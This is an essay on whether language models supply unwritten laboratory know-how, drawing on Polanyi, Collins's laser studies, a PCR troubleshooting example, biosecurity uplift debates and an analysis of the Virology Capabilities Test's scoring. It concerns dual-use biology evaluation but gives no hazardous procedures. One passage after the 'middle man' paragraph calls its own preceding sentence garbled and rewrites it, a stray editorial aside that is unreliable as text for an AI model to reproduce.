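# Whether language models supply laboratory know-how that textbooks and web search do not

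## What laboratory know-how is and why textbooks leave it out

Laboratory know-how is the practical knowledge a person needs to get an experiment to work. Textbooks, journal articles and manuals contain part of it. People who do the work know the rest, such as how hard to press a plunger or which of six possible faults to suspect first, and students have usually learned it by working beside them. Since late 2022 students have also been able to ask a language model, a computer program trained on enormous amounts of text that answers questions in conversation. Whether such a model supplies the know-how that textbooks and web search leave out matters for how fast people learn laboratory science. It also matters for biosecurity, where specialists have often counted on missing know-how as a barrier to misuse.

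A *protocol* is the written step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. *Troubleshooting* is working out why a procedure failed and what to change. *Uplift* is how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone, so a beginner who succeeds with a model has shown uplift only if similar beginners with only the internet do worse. Some writers use "uplift" more loosely for any help a model gives.

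*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that practitioners use but that nobody has written down. Definitions differ on why nobody has. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak define it as skills and insights that people possess but find hard to document or teach. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2000) defines it more broadly, as whatever scientists can pass on in person but either cannot or simply have not put into words.

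### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell", a line quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. For example, people can pick out a familiar face from a million others but usually cannot say how they do it.

Skills work the same way. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) described the physics of staying upright on a bicycle. A rider who tips by an angle α must steer towards that side, on a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. Knowing the formula does not help anyone learn to ride. Memorising a driving manual does not teach a person to drive either; the text becomes useful only as practice turns it into habit and the driver stops thinking about it. Polanyi saw the same thing in science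 teaching. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the shapes in a lung X-ray, and practical classes teach people to recognise rocks and plants. He thought that neither words nor pictures could convey what those classes teach.

He went on to claim that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. That may well be true, but it is too broad to be useful here, because it groups a cyclist's balance, which nobody can explain, with a tip about an unreliable machine, which anyone in the laboratory could explain if a newcomer thought to ask.

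### The laser builders and the three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins spent most of forty years distinguishing these things, beginning with lasers. *The TEA Set* (1974) followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser made a good test case because it was obvious whether it fired. Nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded did so through visits, telephone calls and staff transfers, often after further failures.

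Collins explained one of the reasons in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire had too much inductance (opposition to changes in current) for the laser to fire. A circuit diagram does not show wire length. Builders who worked from the diagram sensibly put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Those who had visited a working laser copied its awkward metal frame, which held the capacitor up near the electrode.

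Know-how also includes knowing which details do not matter. One source laboratory gave the shape of its electrodes as a set of equations, which gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. Collins found one laboratory that could not do this machining at all. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked.

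Collins reported in a 1985 book, quoted on a web page titled *Collins*, that nobody built the laser successfully when the informant was a "middle man". A language model is a kind of middle man, since it learns from what builders wrote down. I would not rely on the parallel, because the evidence covers a few laboratories and one finicky device in its early years.

The last sentence above was garbled. It should read: "The parallel is loose, since the evidence covers a few laboratories and the early years of one device that was hard to get working."

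Much later, Collins sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational tacit knowledge* is know-how people could put into words but usually do not, such as advice that passes between colleagues. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls it tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the learner needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind. *Somatic tacit knowledge* is skill of the body and senses that comes with practice, such as balancing on a bicycle. *Collective tacit knowledge* belongs to a society rather than to any one person. Collins (2010) gives the rules of language as the standard case in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. The three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the learner.

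Collective knowledge matters least here, because everyone would agree that an experiment that yields nothing has failed. The distinction between relational and somatic knowledge matters a great deal, because a system that produces text could in principle pass on relational knowledge. Learners lack that knowledge only because nobody has stated it or because it was stated somewhere they will not look. Researchers dispute how much of it models actually hold. Text alone cannot pass on somatic skill, because reading about a movement does not train the hand.

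Collins, however, holds that somatic knowledge, too, can in principle be explained, and that a robot with fast enough reactions might ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this confuses a task with a person's knowledge of how to do it, because a robot's success changes nothing for the cyclist. The objection seems right for a beginner with a pipette (a hand-held tool for measuring tiny volumes of liquid), since a complete description of good pipetting might help an engineer build a machine but would not steady the beginner's thumb.

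A single instruction can require both relational and somatic knowledge. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example "pipette gently". How gently depends on the molecule, the volume, the thickness of the liquid and the type of pipette. Knowing these factors is relational knowledge, which Olvera makes explicit by listing them. Knowing how to adjust thumb pressure by feel, as experienced people do, is somatic knowledge.

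Troubleshooting may take longer to learn than manual techniques. Jia and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio estimate that manual techniques such as pipetting take days of practice with supervision, or weeks without. They estimate that learning to recognise common failures with documented fixes takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose failures that no document covers takes years. These estimates come from their own time at the bench, and nobody has measured how long each skill takes to learn.

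### Why published methods are incomplete

Scientists often run into these gaps when they try to repeat each other's work. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published from 2010 to 2012. The team could not write a full protocol for any of them without contacting the original authors. Even for one experiment that needed few clarifications, the paper left out catalogue numbers for the materials and the cell density at a key step. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help or never replied. Exact repetition is a stricter standard than getting a technique to work, so this result overstates the trouble an ordinary reader would have. Still, most of the missing details were things that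 someone knew and could have written down.

Errington and colleagues blame incomplete methods sections on word limits, authors' habit of reporting only what they think is important, and a reward system that favours exciting results over full methods. Secrecy also contributes. A member of the Canadian laser laboratory told Collins that a published article gives "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

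Even when researchers publish the crucial detail, readers sometimes cannot use it. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long sapphire crystals keep vibrating once set in motion, and for about twenty years Western groups could not match their figures. The crystal hung from a thread, and the Russians had published that a film of fat on the thread was important, but they could not put into words how much was needed. A Glasgow group matched the measurements in 1999, after a Moscow physicist had worked alongside them, and one of its members told Collins that "there's a feel for what's enough and what's too much". The visitor also taught them to keep making tiny adjustments for days before believing a poor reading. Collins suggested that authors could help by stating how many attempts a result first took and how many it still takes. This would add only a sentence or two, but by convention scientific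 papers leave it out.

### A PCR that yields no product

Biology students everywhere learn the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies one chosen stretch of DNA many times. The experimenter mixes a DNA sample (the template) with two short pieces of DNA that mark the ends of the stretch (the primers), a copying enzyme and the building blocks of DNA. A machine then heats and cools the tube about thirty times. The copies show up as a band on a gel. A student studying gut bacteria might run a PCR on DNA from stool samples and see no band.

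A textbook lists possible causes of a failed PCR, much as published methods papers do. *Palindromic sequence-targeted (PST) PCR* lists a badly designed primer, poor template and a faulty reaction mixture. *Exponential Megapriming PCR (EMP) Cloning* adds primers that fold up on themselves, and recommends varying the temperature at which the primers bind. *Efficient bi-allelic tagging in human induced pluripotent stem cells using CRISPR* recommends changing almost everything, by adjusting the PCR machine's programme or switching enzymes, cleaning up the DNA and ordering more primers.

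None of this is wrong, but the remedies can conflict. *A protocol for characterization of extremely preterm infant gut microbiota* attributes a missing product mostly to too little DNA, which calls for more sample. Occasionally substances in the stool block the enzyme, which calls for diluting the sample tenfold. The protocol does at least specify which remedy to try first. *A quantitative PCR method for measuring absolute telomere length* distinguishes a failure in the control tubes, where the DNA is known to be good, from a failure in the samples alone. If the controls fail too, the student should suspect her reagents or her machine before her DNA. Some useful troubleshooting advice is therefore in print, but it is scattered across papers on other subjects.

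A web search might turn up a forum thread started by someone who also got a blank gel. The replies may contain the kind of advice that colleagues give each other in person. But the person who asked had a different sample and enzyme, and may never have reported what fixed the problem. The student has to judge whether the cases are similar enough for the advice to apply.

She can describe her own case to a language model. She might type that the control tube gave a good band, that the same primers worked last month, and that only the new stool extracts fail. A good answer would suggest that the enzyme is blocked, propose the tenfold dilution, and ask how she extracted the DNA and whether she had changed the kit. Such an answer fits her details, and the question may bring out a fact she had not thought worth mentioning, but the model can also give a wrong answer that sounds just as confident.

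A colleague at the bench can see mistakes that a student cannot report because she does not know she is making them. The student might push the pipette plunger past its first stop before drawing up liquid, so that every volume is off, or leave one tube visibly emptier than its neighbours. A model depends on her account unless she can show it pictures or film. Olvera notes that AI systems can already give live video feedback on laboratory handling.

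### What "the internet" includes

Uplift compares a model with the internet, which offers more know-how than textbooks do. A person with a browser can also reach protocol collections, suppliers' manuals, forums and videos. Forums contain relational tacit knowledge that someone has written down. Videos can convey what Collins calls ostensive knowledge, which people can show but cannot put into words, diagrams or photographs. A film of a skilled hand on a pipette probably teaches more about the movement than any paragraph, including one written by a model, although it cannot correct the viewer's grip. A model could therefore supply much more know-how than a textbook and still give no uplift. Search engines now place model-written summaries above their results, so experimenters also have to make sure that people using web search aren't getting a model's help.

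Web search is limited because the searcher must know what to look for. A physicist whose laser would not fire because of the length of a wire had no reason to search for wire length. Someone who asked him where he had put the capacitor might have found the fault quickly, and a model that asks follow-up questions has at least a chance of doing the same.

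## Three views on whether models can supply it

A model can ask a useful follow-up question only if it learned some laboratory know-how in training, and researchers disagree about how much it could have learned. Some virologists who test models think the leading ones already have a great deal. Writers who have studied why laboratory projects fail think text cannot convey the know-how that decides whether an experiment works. More recently, Jia and colleagues have argued that the phrase "tacit knowledge" groups together very different skills and so makes the barrier seem greater than it is. Nearly all of these people have biological weapons in mind, but their premises are about how anyone learns laboratory work, so routine examples are enough to examine them.

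### The case that models already hold it

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* makes the fullest case that models can supply this know-how. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. Virologists drew on their own experience to write the test's practical questions about virology experiments. Most of the questions ask what went wrong or what to do next.

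The virologist who wrote the essay begins the case by recalling how PhD students used to get help with a failed experiment. They took it to several colleagues, who had each spent between two and twenty years on variations of one technique. The students showed them pictures of gels and pages from their notebooks, and described what they were thinking of trying next. They asked several colleagues because no single one had seen everything that can go wrong.

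SecureBio claims that much of what such colleagues know is written down, but scattered across papers, online forums and patents. On this account, whether knowledge is tacit depends more on what a person has read than on the knowledge itself. A tip in an obscure patent is tacit for every virologist who has not read the patent. Most of this is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, and a model trained on all those sources in effect draws on the knowledge of hundreds of specialists.

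The evidence comes from the VCT, whose answer key records what a few virologists agreed on for each question. Other virologists, answering questions in their own specialities, matched the key less often than the leading models did. SecureBio concludes that the models have absorbed the field's consensus better than most individual virologists have, and calls this "the wisdom of the crowd".

A model can then apply the consensus to a particular case through conversation. A first-year student can describe a failed experiment, show a picture and get guidance that SecureBio compares to a senior colleague's. SecureBio accepts in part the objection that a beginner would not know enough to ask such a detailed question, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to get stuck. The VCT's questions cover the points where virologists expect people without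 experienced help to get stuck.

Attributing the test scores to "the wisdom of the crowd" is an interpretation. SecureBio's account does not trace any answer to a text that a model trained on, and a model might instead have worked out the fault from general biology. The difference is unimportant to a student with a common problem, but it matters more where little has been written. A model that only pooled the papers on Collins's laser would have missed the length of the wire, while one that could reason about inductance might have found it.

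SecureBio also asked some of the participating virologists whether a model as good as they were at such problems would help them. Almost all expected large gains in productivity. Their opinion is useful evidence because they know how they spend their time, but none of them was using such a model, so they were not speaking from experience.

### A test with maths tutors

SecureBio's argument covers know-how that someone has written down. A bolder claim is that a model can study what experts do and explain what the experts themselves have not managed to put into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. Tutoring is very different from laboratory work, but the experiment isolates the relevant question of how a model's explanation of an expert's behaviour affects a novice's performance.

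They used 700 real conversations between tutors and children in the first to fifth grades, which another team had collected. Each conversation breaks off where the child makes a mistake, and comes with the reply a novice tutor gave and the reply an expert teacher would have given. The earlier team had also interviewed four expert tutors about how they choose a reply and condensed their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. These steps represent what experts can say about their own skill.

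Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from the spring of 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process, which it wrote as a list of eight steps. For comparison, they had it write two more lists, one without seeing any conversations and one from the conversations but limited to three steps. They recruited people online who had never tutored maths, assigned them at random to five groups, and asked each person to reply to five children's mistakes. All the groups saw the same three expert replies as examples, and four also received a list of steps.

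GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 on usefulness, meaning whether it would lead the child to find and correct the mistake, and from 0 to 10 on caring. The researchers averaged the two scores, then subtracted the novice's average from the expert's for the same mistake.

| Guidance the novices received | Novices | Experts' lead, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 (0.13 to 1.56) |
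| GPT-4o's steps, written without conversations | 85 | 0.48 (−0.24 to 1.21) |
| GPT-4o's three steps, written from conversations | 94 | 0.46 (−0.25 to 1.18) |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 (−0.28 to 1.13) |
| GPT-4o's eight steps, written from conversations | 91 | −0.09 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

Novices with the eight steps scored about half a point higher than novices with the experts' own account, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The estimated gap between the first group and the experts disappeared, but the confidence interval is wide, so the result does not prove that these novices had become as good as the experts.

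The advantage was mostly in tone. The eight steps scored 0.82 points higher than the experts' account on caring, but the difference in usefulness was small enough to be chance. GPT-4o identified the experts' habit of acknowledging a child's effort before correcting the mistake and made it the second of its eight steps. In the experts' own framework, encouragement was one option among about ten. About 60% of replies from the group with the eight steps opened with something like "Great job", compared with about 40% from the group whose steps GPT-4o had written without conversations. So the model brought out a habit that the interviews had given little prominence. But troubleshooting an experiment is more like finding a child's error than being kind about it, and the model's guidance had no clear advantage over the experts' own at finding errors.

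In a more encouraging comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write replies itself, using different sets of guidance. Its replies were 0.40 and 0.60 points more useful with the steps from the conversations than with general teaching tips from two American colleges. It had evidently learned something about teaching maths as well as about manners. The overall scores did not differ significantly, because the general tips did so well on caring.

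The ability also depended on the model. Guidance from Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in March 2024, led to replies that were no better than those produced without guidance and worse than those produced with the experts' framework.

GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and marked the results, so its marks might have been biased towards its own style. A model from another company gave a similar pattern of scores, and eight experienced tutors who marked a sample mostly ranked the replies in the same order as GPT-4o. Agreement was weaker on usefulness (a correlation of 0.54) than on caring (0.79), so the evidence is weakest on the quality that matters most for troubleshooting. No children took part, and nobody knows whether the replies would have taught them anything.

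The larger difficulty in applying this to biology is that an online tutor works in text, so the transcript contains everything the expert did. The nearest laboratory equivalents would be notebooks, help-desk exchanges and forum threads, which record what people decided but omit most of what they saw and did with their hands.

### The case that text cannot carry it

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists about how their programmes worked. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she starts from the same gap. A protocol, however detailed, holds only what its writers could express in words or formulas. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she gives the example of scientists who say their cells look happy. They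 have learned to recognise this but cannot say what they are seeing. People often do not know they have such knowledge, because they have never noticed that they do something in a particular way.

If experts cannot write down some of their know-how because they are unaware of having it, a model trained on text cannot learn it. Vogel makes the general point in *AI and bio threat assessments* that AI systems work with data people can quantify or codify, though she was discussing the use of AI to assess weapons threats, not its use in the laboratory.

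Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone and failing repeatedly under that person's eye, and says the missing know-how comes from this kind of training. Students sometimes try a pipetting step more than fifty times before it works. Experienced scientists know that their laboratory's incubator runs hot on warm days. They can tell from slight cloudiness whether a solution has about the right concentration of DNA, and they recognise when a bubble has thrown off the reading of a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures concentration by passing light through a sample. They may smell that a culture is contaminated before anything looks wrong under the microscope.

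On this view, a model's advice is one more set of instructions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that beginners cannot tell good advice from bad, because they lack the knowledge to check it, and that AI-written protocols sometimes contain serious errors. Even correct advice needs adapting, because the acidity of the water, the equipment, the reagents and the skills of the staff all differ from those in the protocol's original laboratory. In one state programme she describes, staff received full protocols and samples from another site but could not repeat the work until scientists from that site came to work beside them. Adapting the procedure to the new site took three more years.

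She also objects to defining tacit knowledge as a set of tips that better tools could turn into text. Some tacit knowledge is personal and unconscious. Some belongs to a team, so no member has all of it and much disappears when the team breaks up. An organisation's work habits can help people pass knowledge on or prevent it. A model that advises one person at a time would supply little of that.

The last part of the argument concerns long projects. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that former weapons scientists tended to say at first that the work was easy. When she asked them to go through it from start to finish, they kept adding things a person would need to know, and eventually admitted it was harder than they had thought. Olvera likewise says difficulties arise at every step and affect one another.

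Neither of them puts numbers on this, but suppose that a routine project has ten steps and that a beginner has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a model raises the chance on one step by 15 points, to 95%, the chance for the whole project rises by only about two points, to about 13%.

The same arithmetic also gives a reason to take models seriously. If the help applied to every step, the chance of completing the whole project would rise to about 60%. A student who instead recognises each failure and repeats that step once gets through each step 96% of the time and the whole project about 66% of the time, even if her technique doesn't improve. These figures assume that steps fail independently and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is generous. Still, they suggest that noticing a failure and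 knowing what to repeat can help as much as doing each step better, and a model might be able to help with that.

Olvera and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley are convincing about skill in the hands and senses, but less so when they treat everything people learn at the bench as equally hard to put into words. Olvera has just put the bubble and the warm incubator into words, and a student could learn about both from her or from a model. The case of the two weapons sites has the same weakness. It shows that a protocol was not enough, but not whether the visitors supplied skill that nobody could describe or merely answered questions that the protocol did not cover. Some of Collins's laser builders got help over the telephone, where it could only be given in words. And a beginner who cannot check a model's advice cannot check a forum's either, so the risk of bad advice counts against models only if they mislead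 people more than the internet does.

Olvera concedes that machines may take over some of the handwork. Companies already run automated systems that specialists have tuned to one procedure, down to how fast to draw up a given liquid. Each new procedure needs its own tuning, so she does not think a novice could simply use these systems. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer example, AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and run the instruments. The person making the request needs less practical skill than before. However, people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. Automation of this kind shifts the need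 for know-how from the user to the builders and technicians, so it does not help a novice working alone with a chatbot.

### The case that people misdescribe the barrier

In an October 2026 essay, Jia and colleagues complain that writers use "tacit knowledge" for anything from working a pipette to the tricks that make an obscure protocol succeed. They think the usual classifications explain why a skill is hard to put into words, and that people should judge how much protection inexperience gives by how long the skill takes to learn.

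How hard a skill is to describe and how hard it is to learn are separate questions, so many people may have a skill that nobody can write down. Pipetting is hard to describe, but most students pick it up quickly. An expert's judgement about a strange result may be easy to explain afterwards and still take years to acquire. A skill can also be very hard to learn but unnecessary for the job in hand.

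Jia and colleagues therefore arrange skills along a range from routine execution to expert judgement. Manual techniques are at the easy end, and diagnosing undocumented failures is near the hard end. For skills in between, they estimate that learning to run a whole protocol in order and on time takes weeks to months, and learning to adjust one to new equipment or local conditions takes months to years. They accept that skills at the hard end are real barriers for novices, who usually need mentors to get past them. But they argue that people wrongly attribute the difficulty of expert judgement to laboratory work in general.

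Jia and colleagues argue that many people have already learned the easier laboratory skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. About 7,500 students a year, many of school age, take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems, and amateurs work in community laboratories or at home. Training material is plentiful, and many protocols still work when carried out somewhat clumsily. Jia and colleagues conclude that biosecurity specialists should not rely on inexperience as a safeguard.

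The numbers support only the narrower conclusion that ordinary people can learn basic laboratory skills, which nobody seriously denies. Most graduates and competitors learned with teachers, working equipment and classmates who had recently made the same mistakes, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Olvera would say that this is the apprenticeship they mean. The amateurs are better evidence because many had less supervision, but the essay does not include how many others tried and gave up.

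Brent and McKelvey (2025) had already gone further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. They reject the assumption that tacit knowledge is a dependable barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that they break "tacit knowledge" into separate capabilities and ask of each whether a model could put the guidance into words. They held long dialogues with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on demanding laboratory work.

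Part of this argument depends on Brent and McKelvey's definition, which counts knowledge as tacit only if people cannot easily articulate it. Anything a model articulates therefore stops being tacit. That is reasonable for a tip about diluting a sample, but it leaves open whether some know-how remains that the model cannot put into words. A dialogue between experts and a model cannot answer that question, because someone with little experience would have to act on what the model says.

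SecureBio's two arguments both make the barrier look lower, but they are separate and have different implications for how much a model could help. If a beginner can learn routine skills in a few weeks from videos and manuals, a model can improve little on the internet for those skills, and any uplift should be small. A model has more room to help with problems that documents don't cover, where people need an experienced colleague. Jia and colleagues leave the effect of AI to a later essay. To conclude that a novice with a model can do what a trained scientist does, one would have to accept both their account of the easy skills and SecureBio's earlier claim about expert troubleshooting.

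### Where the arguments meet the evidence

All sides agree that laboratory work requires more than protocols, and that people can pass on some of the rest in words. They disagree about what the tests of models measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a trial with beginners in a real laboratory, describes the VCT and LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions from the research organisation FutureHouse, as tests of factual knowledge and short tasks on a screen. It says they miss the hand skill and other physical know-how needed to make a protocol work. SecureBio says that the VCT tests knowledge people share in lab meetings and hallway conversations, and that the test's makers removed every question non-experts could answer by searching the web.

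Both descriptions could be right, since a written question can test relational knowledge but not manual skill. A failed web search shows only that particular people did not find an answer in a limited time, and the answer may still be in print. SecureBio's own explanation of the scores requires the answers to be in print somewhere, in pieces. The VCT can show that a model has knowledge that is hard to find, which may be just as useful to a student with a blank gel as knowledge that was never written down.

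Sources also disagree about when models acquired this knowledge. SecureBio puts it early, because the first model to outscore the typical expert on the VCT came out in February 2024, months before the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Brent and McKelvey also judged models from 2024 to be sufficient. The tutoring experiment suggests that a model's release date is a poor guide to its ability, because GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku came out within a few months of each other and only GPT-4o could turn expert behaviour into useful advice. Models may also score highly on set questions well before they can give reliable advice over weeks of real work, where one confidently stated mistake can set a beginner back several days.

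A model's knowledge helps a novice only if she can get it out. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, beginners cannot judge the answers they receive and may not know which details to mention in the question. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, helped to test this on written problems. It reports that non-experts with models beat non-experts with only the internet on nearly every task. The exception was a long virology task for which the organisers had supplied a key reference paper, and Scale AI thinks this probably reduced the advantage of having a model. If so, models help partly by finding the right text, which is valuable but falls short of a colleague's judgement.

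Written problems cannot show whether the advice works at the bench. Active Site, which ran the laboratory trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that models from mid-2025 gave beginners no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks, though there were signs of modest help on individual ones. Olvera's argument predicts that pattern, but so does the simpler explanation that the models' advice was often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' transcripts and found frequent errors in that advice.

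## The Virology Capabilities Test and what it measures

When SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the VCT in April 2025, they reported that o3, then OpenAI's leading model, had outscored nearly every virologist they tested. Frequent errors are surprising in models that can troubleshoot better than specialists. The beginners in the laboratory trial used models from about the same time. Before considering why those models helped them so little in the laboratory, this section examines what kind of question o3 answered and who decided which answers were right.

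### How SecureBio built the test

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of research experience at graduate level. Their average experience was just under six years, about the length of an American doctorate, so an "expert" can be a student as well as an established specialist. Many signed up after talking to SecureBio's staff at a virology conference, because the project was hard to explain in an email to a stranger.

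SecureBio reports that 68 virologists submitted over 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary from the Center for AI Safety's side of the project, puts the number of virologists at 57. SecureBio's figure is better for submissions because SecureBio ran the process and specifies what it counted. The lower figure may include only the virologists whose questions were kept, but neither organisation explains the difference.

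Other virologists then reviewed and edited each question, without reviewers and writers knowing each other's identities. After that, people without expertise tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. These steps eliminated more than a third of the submissions. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 included an image and 101 were text only.

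The questions cover virology methods that have medical uses but could also be misused, along with closely related methods. SecureBio left out a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous. It also left out general molecular and cell biology, so the VCT doesn't cover problems like a blank PCR gel.

Her problem can still show how the format works. An invented question might explain that the control tube gave a good band, that the new stool extracts gave none, and that the primers were the same in both. It might then offer five statements:

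- The primers have probably broken down.
- Something in the extracts may be blocking the enzyme.
- Diluting the extracts tenfold is worth trying.
- The PCR machine is probably heating to the wrong temperature.
- Adding DNA that is known to work to one of the failed tubes would help to find the cause.

The second, third and fifth statements are right. The fifth describes the kind of check a colleague would suggest, because if good DNA also fails in that tube, something in the extract must be stopping the reaction. Anyone who picks the second and third but misses the fifth scores zero.

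### How the experts took it

To find out how well virologists do on such questions, SecureBio asked them which methods they knew best and gave each of them questions on those methods. According to AI Frontiers, nobody received a question they had helped to write or review. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource, including the internet, except language models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of written problems that Scale AI carried out with SecureBio.

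The virologists averaged 22.1%, and o3 scored 43.8%, but o3 answered all 322 questions while each virologist answered only a selection. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each virologist on that person's selection, and o3 did better than 94% of them. (AI Frontiers places it in the 95th percentile.) This second comparison is fairer, and it favours the virologists in one respect, because they were answering questions on the subjects they had chosen as their best.

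Luck in the choice of questions cannot explain the gap between o3's score and the experts'. If the 322 questions are a fair sample of the problems virologists meet, o3's score has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and the gap is more than four times that. Scores based on fewer questions are less precise. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used only the 101 text questions, and its margins for the models it tested ranged from about six to about eight points. It gives the experts' score with a margin of zero, presumably because it copied a single reference figure.

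Individual virologists' rankings are less certain than their average score. A person who answers ten questions can only score in multiples of 10%, so one lucky answer moves her past many others. On a harder biology test that SecureBio also runs, the only specialist to beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions. The figure "94% of virologists" is therefore best read as "nearly all of those tested".

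### All-or-nothing scoring

An average of 22% sounds dismal for people working in their own speciality, but much of the reason is the marking. Questions in the usual format have between 4 and 10 statements, and the answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the rule as a formula:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

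N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of statements that the answer key lists as correct for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set that the person or model picked. The term 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ] equals 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that every question has five statements and that judging one correctly makes a person no more likely to judge the next correctly. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will then get about 22% of questions right (0.74⁵), which is what the experts scored. Someone who judges 85% correctly will get about 44%, which is what o3 scored. Someone who judges 55% correctly, barely better than guessing, will get about 5%, close to what novices with only the internet scored in Zhang and colleagues' study.

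On these assumptions, o3 scored 44% to the experts' 22% because it misjudged 15% of the statements and they misjudged 26%. This is a real advantage, but the difference in error rates is much less dramatic than the difference in scores.

Real questions vary in length, and length makes a large difference:

| Statements judged correctly | Score with 4 statements | Score with 5 | Score with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
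| 50% (guessing) | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 55% | 9% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 74% | 30% | 22% | 5% |
| 85% | 52% | 44% | 20% |

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because someone who understands what went wrong will probably judge all five statements correctly, while someone who does not may be guessing on all of them. A virologist who fully understood a fifth of the questions and tossed a coin for each statement in the rest would also score between 22% and 23%, but she would have judged only 60% of the statements correctly. The published scores alone are not enough to tell whether the experts usually came close to a fully correct answer or understood some questions fully and guessed on the others.

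Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements the novices in their study would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. The same count for the virologists and o3 would show how far off their wrong answers were.

The strict marking reduces lucky guesses. Guessing scores 25% on an ordinary multiple-choice question with four options, but only about 3% on a VCT question with five statements. However, the rule treats all mistakes alike. In the PCR example, a student who missed only the fifth statement would still dilute her sample and probably get her band, while a student who also blamed the primers might spend a week waiting for new ones. Both score zero, so the scores are better at separating knowledge from guesswork than at showing how useful an answer would be.

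The rule can also penalise models for their formatting. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which the marking software then treated as blank. Reflection AI removed the sign before marking, as the scores would otherwise have understated what those models knew.

### Who decides what is right

The answer keys record agreement among a few virologists, so their accuracy depends on the quality of the peer review. SecureBio does not describe anyone repeating the experiments. A contributor may know what solved her problem, but a reviewer can only judge whether her explanation is convincing.

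Faulty keys may be the reason that specialists match them on only 22% of questions in their own field. Imagine if the PCR question had a sixth statement, that adding more of the extract is worth trying. A researcher who works with samples from premature babies, which contain little DNA, might agree. A colleague whose samples contain plenty of DNA might think it would only add more of whatever is blocking the enzyme. Each could be marked wrong by a key the other had written, even though both are competent.

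SecureBio's "wisdom of the crowd" explanation assumes that the answer keys reflect a real consensus, and the models' scores partly support this. If the keys were mostly arbitrary, o3 could not have matched 44% of them, because guessing would have matched a few per cent at most. It is also unlikely to have memorised them, since Meta lists the VCT among its private tests, which are not in the public domain. The keys must therefore reflect something o3 learned elsewhere. But this may be the field's usual opinion about why such experiments fail, which is often but not always correct for a particular experiment.

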